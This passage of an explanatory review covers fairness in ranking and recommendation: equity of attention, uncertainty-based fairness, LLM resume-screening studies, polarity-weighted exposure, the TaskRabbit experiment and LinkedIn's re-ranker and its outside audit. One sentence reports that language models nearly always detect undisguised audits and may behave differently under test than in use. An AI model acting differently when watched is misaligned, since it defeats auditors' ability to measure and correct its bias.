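With PFA, normalised DCG fell by about 6 per cent for beauty products, 6 per cent for films and television and 13 per cent for beers, although Li and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. A platform can reduce the loss by giving accuracy more weight in training, but it cannot set a firm limit on the loss as it can with θ. Changing the fairness target also requires retraining the correction, though this takes much less computation than retraining the whole recommender.

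*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does set a limit on lost quality. It studies systems in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search. For each topic, the method adjusts the model that ranks the documents, with a penalty for moving scores far from their original values. It then chooses the settings with the least unfairness on a validation set, among those that lower the rate of correct answers by no more than 0.5 points. The limit applies to the answers users receive, which matter more to them than DCG. But it covers only the average over the validation set, so it doesn't limit the loss on each search, and the loss on new questions could be larger.

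PFA's corrections depend only on the user and the item, so they share the main limitation of separate scoring. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) suggests a way around this, although it studies a model's errors on rare categories, not fairness between groups. It proves that the right correction for a candidate label can depend on the other labels on the shortlist, and therefore adds a term that averages over them. A fairness correction with a similar term could take into account the other items in the list without solving an integer program for every search.

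## What if the relevance scores or attention estimates are wrong?

Biega and colleagues' integer program uses a candidate's relevance score to set both how much attention the candidate deserves and how much quality searchers appear to lose when the candidate moves up the list. A score that is too low therefore harms the candidate in both ways.

Suppose M and N are equally good, but a model gives M a score of 0.5 and N a score of 0.4. Assume also that only first place counts for attention and quality. With relevance as the gain, putting N first gives a quality ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 forbids this, so M comes first in every search, although searchers would lose nothing by seeing N first.

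Loosening the threshold to θ = 0.8 lets the program put N first, but the wrong relevance score still distorts the target. It gives N 4/9 of the total relevance, so over nine searches M comes first five times and N four times. The unfairness score then returns to zero. By true merit each should have come first 4.5 times, so the true unfairness score is 1.

The threshold can also allow a real loss of quality. Suppose two candidates have scores of 0.50 and 0.48, but the second candidate's true relevance is 0.30. Putting the second candidate first gives a measured quality ratio of 0.96 but a true ratio of 0.60.

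Randomised rankings have the same weakness. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) builds on a version of Singh and Joachims's linear program that uses the same list of relevance scores in both the quality objective and the fairness condition.

### What relevance has to measure

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, suggest that researchers adopted relevance as a measure of worthiness largely for convenience. Relevance scores were originally meant to put results in a useful order for searchers. Job seekers gain most from the attention of employers who are likely to hire them, while employers want qualified people who will stay. A score that reflects one side's interests may therefore not suit the other.

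They propose five criteria that scores should meet before a platform uses them to share out attention, and they tested scores learned from simulated clicks:

| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Better candidates have higher scores on average | Met |
| Consistency | Scores settle down as training continues | Met |
| Stability | Repeated training runs give similar scores | Met |
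| Comparability | Ratios between scores match ratios between true merits | Met for groups, not for individuals |
| Availability | Every candidate has an unbiased score, and the scores are distributed like true merit | Not met |

Comparable scores matter most for equity of attention, which divides attention in proportion to relevance. Suppose two candidates' true merits are 0.50 and 0.25, but their scores are 0.50 and 0.40. The scores put them in the right order, but the second candidate is due 44 per cent of the attention under these scores instead of 33 per cent.

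The tests used two artificial datasets and one of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items. Simulated searchers clicked on items in the top ten places, and a ranking model learned from the clicks with a standard correction for position bias. On all three datasets, the rank correlation between the model's scores and true relevance (0.09, 0.23 and 0.27) was below the 0.3 that Balagopalan and colleagues had set as the minimum for individual comparability.

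Two of these tests measure their criteria only roughly. A rank correlation compares the order of the items, not the ratios between their scores. The availability test compared continuous scores with true relevance in at most five grades, so the two distributions were almost certain to differ. The scores passed the credibility test, but it required only that median scores rise with the true grade, and the scores for different grades overlapped considerably.

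The errors had little effect on measured fairness. When the researchers assessed the same rankings with true and with predicted relevance, the results differed by about 2 per cent at most. But an error that hardly affects this assessment can matter more when a program uses the wrong target to reorder lists. The researchers also tried two re-rankers, but they reported the fairness of the new lists only by predicted relevance, so the experiment does not show how fair those lists were by true relevance.

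Past rankings also limit what a platform can learn from clicks, because users can respond only to items they have examined, as *Beyond Exposure* (2026) notes.

### When searchers underrate a group

Correcting clicks for position does not remove the effect of searchers' prejudices. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, model this effect by multiplying the true relevance of everyone in the underrated group by a factor β (beta). At β = 0.8, a candidate with a true relevance of 0.5 appears to have 0.4, as N does.

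One experiment used scores from an Indian university entrance exam as true merit and lowered one gender's scores by about 40 per cent (β = 0.6). The lowered scores still produced a ranking with a normalised DCG of 0.97 for the top ten, but they made that gender's target exposure, relative to the other gender's, 40 per cent too low. With film ratings, grouped by the films' country of origin, normalised DCG stayed at 0.998 while the target was again about 40 per cent too low. A platform could therefore have excellent ranking quality and still aim for a very unfair division of attention.

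### Fairness when merit is uncertain

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) replaces each score with a probability distribution. If two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, the first is probably stronger, but the evidence is weak. Always ranking the first applicant higher would treat that evidence as conclusive.

Their standard is that a candidate should appear among the top k places about as often as the candidate is likely to be among the k best. A parameter, φ (phi), sets how strictly this applies. For every candidate x and every k:

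P(x appears in the top k places) ≥ φ × P(x is among the k best)

At φ = 1 the ranking is fully fair by this definition, and at φ = 0 there is no constraint.

Suppose that M's score of 0.5 and N's score of 0.4 are averages of such distributions, and that N has a 40 per cent chance of being the better candidate. At φ = 1, N must come first in 40 per cent of searches, which gives an average quality ratio of 0.92. At φ = 0.5, N must come first in only 20 per cent, and the ratio rises to 0.96.

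The platform can achieve full fairness simply by drawing a possible merit for each candidate from that candidate's distribution and sorting by the drawn merits, a method known as Thompson sampling. For lower values of φ, a linear program finds the place probabilities with the highest expected quality. The platform then converts these probabilities into orderings, as with Singh and Joachims's earlier program.

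This makes fairness the constraint and quality the objective, so φ sets no firm limit on lost quality. A platform could instead fix a minimum average quality and maximise φ, which is still a linear program. For M and N, a minimum average ratio of 0.96 would give φ = 0.5. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.9 in every list would still keep N out of first place.

Unlike equity of attention, φ-fairness justifies sharing only by uncertainty about merit. If the platform were certain that M was slightly better, φ-fairness would put M first every time, while equity of attention would still give N 44 per cent. Under φ-fairness only the order of merits matters, so rescaling the scores changes nothing. This avoids having to choose a zero point, but it ignores how much better one candidate is than another. At φ = 1, a candidate with a 1 per cent chance of being outstanding and otherwise no merit can come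 first at most 1 per cent of the time against a rival known to have moderate merit.

Full fairness can also greatly reduce ranking quality. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a job portal knows of one good candidate from a majority group. It also knows that one of ten candidates from a minority group is slightly better, but not which one. Full fairness requires the portal to recommend each minority candidate a tenth of the time, which lowers expected quality by about 90 per cent. The researchers see an advantage in this, because it gives the portal a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates.

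The loss was much smaller in their experiments. On lists of 40 films, with merit estimated from a tenth of the available ratings, full fairness lowered normalised DCG by less than one percentage point. In other settings, the drop was at most 2 per cent.

They also ran a live trial at KDD 2020, a data science conference, where a recommender suggested papers to 461 participants. One group saw papers in order of estimated relevance, and the other saw them in a fair random order. The fair order roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.30. Both groups viewed about 10.8 pages of recommendations per person.

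The trial was too small to show that the fair order did participants little harm. Those who saw it read 28 per cent fewer abstracts and added 41 per cent fewer papers to their calendars, though they bookmarked more. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the true effect could be zero or a substantial loss. The trial also derived its uncertainty about the scores from the assumption that every accepted paper must be highly relevant to someone, rather than from data on how often the scores were wrong.

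Modelling uncertainty helps with random error but not with bias. If the distribution underrates a group, the φ-fair ranking will carry the same bias. Singh and colleagues accept this and argue that value judgements belong in the distribution, where other people can inspect and dispute them. For example, an admissions officer who thinks private tutoring inflates test scores would have to state by how much.

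### When the attention model is wrong

An error in the attention weights affects the fairness side of the program. It leaves the measured quality ratio alone, provided that the platform uses DCG's standard discount there. The four lists shown earlier (A-C-B, A-C-B, B-A-C, B-C-A) gave A, B and C exactly the attention they deserved, on the assumption that the three places bring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Other weights would give different totals:

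| True attention by place | A's total | B's total | C's total | True unfairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If searchers pay more attention to first place than the platform assumes, C gets only half of its fair share, even though the program's unfairness score is zero.

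Measuring the average weights better would reduce this error, but no single set of weights fits every list. Heuss and colleagues consider outliers, which are items that stand out from their neighbours, such as a paper with far more citations than the others on the page. Earlier research had found that outliers attract more attention than their position predicts. When a list contains one, the attention that the other items get is also unknown, so the platform cannot tell whether its rankings are fair. Relevance scores learned from clicks can also be wrong, because clicks that result from the extra attention may be counted as signs of relevance.

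Their remedy, FELIX, avoids showing such lists where it can. It uses the fact that the same place probabilities usually correspond to many different mixtures of orderings:

1. Solve the linear program for the probability of each item in each place.
2. Convert the probabilities into a mixture of lists.
3. Keep the lists without outliers.
4. Add the other lists back together as a table of probabilities and convert it again, which may combine the items differently.
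5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep whatever lists remain.

Heuss and colleagues tested FELIX on academic searches from the TREC fair-ranking data, with ten papers per list. A paper counted as an outlier if its citation count was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the list's average. After 20 rounds, the chance of showing a list with an outlier fell from 39 to 20 per cent on the 2020 data and from 30 to 12 per cent on the 2019 data. Expected quality and measured fairness hardly changed, because each paper kept the same probability of appearing in each position.

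With FELIX, one list in five on the 2020 data still contained an outlier. FELIX also needs more candidates than places in the list, since rearranging the same ten papers does not change which one stands out. When fairness is judged by group and there are only two groups, the solution may be a mixture of two orderings, which leaves FELIX little to recombine. No real users took part, so although FELIX produced fewer lists with outliers, the test does not show that the attention people paid became fairer.

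### Scores from language models

Employers increasingly use large language models to compare candidates, and a platform could feed the models' judgements into a re-ranker. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of CVs for which the right answer was known. They wrote a CV to match a job advertisement, then added or removed one to three relevant qualifications. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

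When the CVs differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in about 90 per cent of pairs, GPT-5 in about 87 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B in only about 47 per cent. When they differed by three, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both reached about 99 per cent. For most models, more than 80 per cent of the errors were failures to choose a candidate, not choices of the weaker one. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but accuracy was lower on real CVs than on these generated ones.

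When a model declines to choose between two candidates, a re-ranker can treat them as tied and alternate them with no measured loss of ranking quality. A system that requires a precise score for every candidate loses this information. Some models wrongly chose between equally qualified candidates for software jobs. GPT-5 declined to choose in 98 per cent of pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18 per cent.

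The evidence on demographic bias is mixed. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equal candidates, many chose white men least often, but GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used CVs with subtle cultural markers but no names, and found that models consistently ranked Chinese and Caucasian candidates highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias between groups when models had a clear job description.

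Averages can hide large individual differences. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with a name associated with Hispanic men and 85 with a name associated with South Asian women. If the integer program used those scores and only first place counted, ranking the lower-scoring CV first would give a quality ratio of about 0.92 (78/85). A threshold of 0.95 would forbid that ranking, although the CVs differ only in the name.

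Some apparent bias comes from the audit method. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that when an audit forces a model to choose between two CVs, format and position alone can make one group's selection rate appear to be 39 per cent of another's.

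There is firmer evidence that input order matters. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that the order in which a language model receives candidates can change their scores and final ranking. Reversing the input order lowered the average performance of *ResRank* (2026), a language-model ranker for search results, by more than 6 points. The effect does little harm to quality in ordinary use, because the first retrieval stage supplies documents in rough order of relevance.

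Consistent errors in scores are a greater problem for fairness over time than random errors, which tend to cancel out over many searches. If retrieval always lists the same candidates first, the language model may favour them every time. The integer program would then count that advantage as merit and would not correct it. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) found models that reason before answering only slightly fairer than other rankers, so they are not an obvious solution.

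### Ignoring, correcting and checking the scores

A platform that doesn't trust its scores can aim for equal attention, as Biega and colleagues suggest. This removes relevance from the fairness target but not from the quality constraint. At θ = 0.9, N would still never come first, even if its target were half the attention. To let N come first, the platform must also lower θ or use a different measure of quality. Equal attention gives poor matches as much attention as good ones, so it suits a list of qualified candidates better than a list of everyone who applied.

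Correcting the relevance scores can fix both the measure of ranking quality and the estimate of how much attention each candidate deserves. If the platform knows that searchers rate N's group at 0.8 times its true relevance, it can divide N's score of 0.4 by 0.8. Both candidates then score 0.5, so swapping them gives a quality ratio of 1, and each deserves half the attention.

Finding the factor is harder, because a platform cannot move a person to another group the way it can move an item to another place to measure position bias. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore assume that true merit has the same distribution in both groups, and choose the factor that makes the observed scores match. They pool many queries, because matching the groups within each query would amount to giving them equal exposure in every query.

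On the exam data, their method estimated the factor at 0.55 when its true value was 0.60, probably because the two genders' real scores differed. It still recovered most of the lost fairness, bringing target exposure to within about 10 per cent of the right level instead of 40 per cent. The method cannot distinguish a real difference between the groups from prejudice, and it does not correct individual scores that are wrong for other reasons.

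Language models need a different correction. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) found that rankers trained on shuffled lists still did worse when the relevant passage was not first. Its method adjusts for position and varies where relevant passages appear in training, which made performance depend much less on input order. A platform can also shuffle the candidates before each search so that the same people don't always benefit from being listed first. Neither approach removes a bias against the content of a CV.

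Audits can check the scores against judgements from outside the system. Castleman and colleagues' method lets an employer generate new test CVs from its own job advertisements, without past hiring records. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* points out that a ranker can have high average quality while systematically demoting one version of a candidate, so an audit should examine positions in the list as well as scores.

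Outside judgements can also be wrong. Human recruiters can be biased, and paid annotators find it hard to judge what another searcher needs. Test CVs with a known right answer avoid these problems, but they cover only clear differences, such as an extra qualification. Most real applicants differ in several ways at once. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always detect an undisguised audit, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

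## Does fairer exposure help the people ranked?

The methods described so far share out attention because it may lead to jobs, bookings or sales. But some attention harms the person who gets it, and an employer who notices a candidate may still choose someone else.

### Attention that does harm

Ranking first in a search for "rude dentist" harms a dentist's business. A program that counts all attention as a benefit may still use such a search to make up a dentist's shortfall in attention. The unfairness score then falls even though the dentist is worse off. Balagopalan and colleagues call this fairwashing, because the rankings look fairer than they are.

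Suppose two dentists, U and V, are equally relevant to every search, and first place brings 0.7 of the attention and second place 0.3. A search for "good dentist" puts U first, which gives U a surplus of 0.2 and V a deficit of 0.2. The next search is for "rude dentist":

| Order for "rude dentist" | Score if all attention counts as good | Score if this attention counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| V-U | 0 | 0.8 |
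| U-V | 0.8 | 0 |

The ordinary program ranks V first and gets a perfect fairness score, although U has received most of the good attention and V most of the bad.

Balagopalan and colleagues correct this by multiplying both attention and relevance by the query's polarity, p, which runs from 1 for a flattering search to −1 for an unflattering one. In the simplest version of the program, the cost of putting candidate i in position j becomes:

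cost(i, j) = |b(i) + p × (w(j) − r(i))|

The balance b(i) now adds up signed amounts from past searches. The platform sets p before the solver starts, so the program is still linear. When p is −1, the top places tend to go to people who have had more than their share of good attention. Relevance still counts, so a dentist whose patients often complain of rudeness is due more harmful attention than one whose patients rarely do.

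When the researchers measured the same rankings with and without polarity, every fairness measure changed. Ignoring polarity often made the rankings look fairer, especially between groups. This was partly by design in the artificial data, where the researchers had women get attention only in unflattering searches. For Wikipedia articles, a language model judged the sentiment of each query, but a grim topic does not make attention harmful to an article. The doctor ratings, where people labelled the queries by hand, are closer to a real case. How much polarity matters elsewhere depends on how common unflattering searches are, and they are probably rare on a job site.

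The same weight could represent the economic value of a high rank instead of sentiment. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest this value as another property to include. An electrician gains more from ranking high in a search for rewiring a house than in one for changing a light fitting, and suitable weights would make the program count the first more heavily.

### From attention to hiring

Even well-weighted attention does not guarantee fair outcomes. Patro and colleagues warn that customers and employers may discriminate between people who get the same exposure. If employers contact 10 per cent of the men they notice and 5 per cent of the women, women who get as much attention as men will receive only a third of the contacts. They would need twice as much attention to receive as many contacts as men.

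Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether a fairer list changes whom people choose. They recruited 1,079 online workers in the United States to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelance help: one for moving assistance, one for event staffing and one for shopping. Participants picked four people from each list in order of preference.

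Every list had seven men and three women, and the women were mostly near the bottom of TaskRabbit's order. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three rankings: TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or a fair order from the re-ranker DetGreedy. The fair order put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. In further versions, the researchers swapped the candidates' genders.

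These are the percentages of choices that went to women, who made up 30 per cent of the candidates:

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | First only | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Moving assistance | All four | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | First only | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
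| Shopping | First only | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The fair order had a large effect on first choices but a much smaller one on all four choices, so it helps women most when an employer hires only one person. A random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices for each job, so much of the benefit came simply from replacing TaskRabbit's order.

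By TaskRabbit's own relevance scores, with relevance as the gain, the fair order lowers DCG by only 0.1 to 0.7 per cent, depending on the list. The loss is small because the scores on each list were close together. Even a program that allows only a very small loss, with θ at 0.99, could have returned the same order.

The effect depended on the candidates' records. In one set, the men had generally completed far more jobs than the women, and the fair order raised women's share of first choices for moving work only from 4.8 to 12.3 per cent. In another, the women's records were as good as or better than most of the men's, so participants already chose them often. Their share of all four choices for event staffing fell from 49.2 to 46.9 per cent under the fair order. The fair order raised women's share of all four choices most consistently in the set where women had records similar to the men's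 but were ranked in the last three places.

Employers' own preferences mattered too. After allowing for candidates' records and places in the ranking, participants were less likely to choose women for moving work than for event staffing. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking is less effective where employers have a lasting gender preference. Their percentages support the narrower claim that women remained less popular for moving work than for the other jobs. Women's share rose most in moving work, both among first choices and among all four. When men were the minority, they also did best in moving work, where they received 30.9 per cent of all choices under the fair ranking.

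In written answers, a few participants described applying their own ideas of fairness, such as favouring inexperienced candidates, or passing over one group for one job and making up for it in the next. Such choices may partly undo the effect of re-ranking or add to it, and a model based only on position cannot predict which.

The experiment is good evidence that order affects choices, but nobody was hired. Participants earned 85 cents and had little to lose from a poor choice. The researchers also selected lists where women ranked low, so that a fair order could help them. On the other hand, all ten candidates fitted on one page. On a real site with long lists, moving someone from the third page to the first could matter more.

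### LinkedIn's re-ranker

DetGreedy came from LinkedIn, where Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed it for the tool that recruiters use to find candidates. For each search, LinkedIn works out the proportion of women and men among everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria. The re-ranker then tries to keep each group's count in the top k places between two limits:

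proportion × k, rounded down ≤ count ≤ proportion × k, rounded up

The algorithm fills the list from the top, like Celis and colleagues' greedy method, except that a group about to fall below its minimum gets the next place. If women make up 20 per cent of the qualified candidates, the top five must include at least one woman and the top ten at least two, but the first four places can all go to men.

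This enforces group representation but does not limit lost quality, so the highest-scoring woman must appear by fifth place even if her score is far below the men's. The method also does not track each person's exposure from one search to the next, so someone repeatedly ranked just below the top gets no compensation.

LinkedIn tested the re-ranker for three weeks in 2018. It randomly gave half of several hundred thousand recruiters the fairer lists and the other half the ordinary ones:

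| Measure | Ordinary ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |
| Messages accepted by candidates | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. A skew of −0.259 means the group had about 77 per cent of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99 per cent. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranker for all users of the tool worldwide.

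The test shows that much fairer lists need not reduce recruiters' activity. It does not show that they helped women, because Geyik and colleagues reported total messages but not hires or messages by gender. Since the total barely changed, any increase in messages to women must have been largely offset by fewer messages to men.

LinkedIn later added other measures, including a "diversity nudge" that alerts recruiters when the gender balance of a talent pool is uneven (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). The nudge encourages recruiters to widen the search without changing the ranking.

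*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out a broader LinkedIn policy that separates equal treatment by the company's models from "product equity", meaning efforts to produce fairer results. For scarce opportunities, it defines equal treatment as predictive parity, which means that people with the same score should be equally likely to succeed, whatever their group. If 80 men and 20 women qualify for a job, a model can meet this standard and still show mostly men. The paper classes representative re-ranking as a product equity measure because such re-ranking deliberately changes the outcome for a group. It also acknowledges that predictive parity alone may preserve existing inequalities.

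### What outsiders found in 2025

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, checked the system without LinkedIn's help. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, using a cheaper version of the recruiter tool. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and the results matched their own manual labels in 95 per cent of 5,700 checks.

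In nearly every search for a specific job, women made up a smaller share of the top 25 places than of all the candidates returned. The gap mostly disappeared after about 75 to 100 places. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the average skew at the end of each of the first four pages was significantly worse than LinkedIn's published figure of −0.011.

Behzad and colleagues infer from the shrinking gap that LinkedIn probably still uses some form of re-ranking by group. The narrowing is weak evidence of this, because the proportion of women in the top k must approach their proportion in the whole list as k grows. Several of the lists had fewer than 200 candidates, so the gap would have narrowed considerably by place 100 without any re-ranking.

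Comparing the skew with −0.011 is also a strict test near the top. If 10 per cent of candidates are women, LinkedIn's 2019 rule requires only two women in the top 25, a skew of −0.22. Behzad and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the best possible skew at each position, and women were still under-represented in the very top ranks. But the rule allows counts below the best possible, so some of the remaining gap could occur even if LinkedIn followed the rule exactly. The auditors also couldn't see candidates who were too distant from their account in LinkedIn's network, so their lists may have differed from those that LinkedIn balanced.

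The auditors also repeated many of the searches on five consecutive days and counted how many people dropped out of the top places. Women's drop-out rate was about seven percentage points higher than men's in both the top 25 and the top 50. So even if a woman and a man started with similar places, the woman would be less likely to still be there when a recruiter searched again a few days later. The auditors could not tell whether people disappeared because they had found jobs or because the ranking changed. They saw no diversity nudges in their searches.

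### Newcomers, rare appearances and large firms

Equity of attention, the rule behind the integer program, depends on people appearing in repeated searches. A translator of a rare language may appear in three searches a year. If one of them gives the translator too little exposure, the program can make up for it only in the other two, and both of those lists must also meet the quality threshold. If someone appears once and then leaves the site, any shortfall is never made up.

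Newcomers start with a balance of zero, and Biega and colleagues expect the quality constraint to keep them from ranking too low in searches where they are highly relevant. This works only if the platform can recognise that relevance. A new seller with no reviews or past sales may have a low score for lack of data, and equity of attention will then give the seller little chance to prove the score wrong. Patro and colleagues add that a lack of early exposure may threaten small businesses.

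Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest setting aside a small share of sessions, such as 5 per cent, to show people who might be qualified but on whom the model has too little data. If they do well, the results enter the training data and their scores rise in the other 95 per cent. An integer program could do the same by using a lower θ for newcomers in some searches. The platform would then use part of the allowed loss in ranking quality to improve its scores as well as fairness.

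Sellers could also abuse a fresh start. Patro and colleagues warn that a seller may create several copies of a profile, which can make fairness methods increase inequality instead of reducing it. With balances, a seller who has had far more than a fair share of exposure could erase the surplus by opening a new account. Identity checks would make this harder, but would also require the platform to hold more information about each seller.

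Keeping one account for each brand would prevent some of these tricks. Under exact equity, larger firms would get more exposure in total, but no more than if each of their products had its own account. Pooling does change how that exposure is divided within the firm. An agency with 20 equally good cleaners could receive its full share while one cleaner gets all of it. If the purpose is to protect individual incomes, each cleaner should have a separate account.

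Tracking balances also requires the platform to keep a record of everyone it ranks. Patro and colleagues list several legal obstacles to fair ranking, including privacy, limits on how long a company may keep data, and rules against collecting more than necessary. A running balance per person reveals less than a full search history, but if the platform deletes it, that person loses any attention they are owed.

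### Missing and uncertain group labels

A group-based re-ranker such as DetGreedy needs to know people's gender or race, which many have not stated. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's members in the United States have stated their race or ethnicity in its survey. LinkedIn therefore uses surnames, locations and the survey answers to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each group. It encrypts these estimates, combines them to measure fairness across many people, and then discards them.

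Estimates of group membership that are good enough for measuring an average can be too poor for ranking individuals. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates belong to a minority and a platform guesses correctly 95 per cent of the time for everyone. About 17 per cent of the people labelled as minority members would then belong to the majority. If the guesses were right only 72 per cent of the time, which is how often the auditors' automated labels for race agreed with their manual ones, that share would rise to about 61 per cent, and a re-ranker that reserved places for the labelled group would mostly promote members of the majority.

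Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues refuse to adjust scores with deliberately blurred labels because LinkedIn would knowingly give some members the wrong score. They first look for a remedy that uses no demographic data, such as better training data or additional relevant features. They accept group labels as a last resort, with restricted access, if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. In a test case on profile recommendations, where the model underestimated women, they tried the alternatives and still chose to use gender.

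Covering several characteristics at once multiplies the number of groups, so two genders and three age bands give six. Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets its minimums with up to three groups but can miss them with four or more. Their slower alternative, DetConstSort, can revise earlier places and always meets the minimums. Smaller groups also have fewer members with known labels, so label errors matter more.

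The law adds further uncertainty. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write that companies have no clear legal or policy process for using demographic data to correct a model. Behzad and colleagues find it unclear how hiring law applies to online recruitment, and point to *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit still in progress when they published in November 2025.

Under the four-fifths ratio, a rule of thumb in US employment law, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* applies the ratio to how often candidates stay in the top places after their demographic details are changed. This can reveal a biased ranker, but it does not measure whom employers choose.

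In the TaskRabbit experiment, placing women second, fourth and sixth had different effects on how often they were chosen first. For moving work, this fair order raised the ratio of women's to men's rates of being chosen first from 0.27 to 0.89, which passes the test. Among the candidates where the women had completed fewer jobs, the same order raised the ratio only from 0.12 to 0.33.
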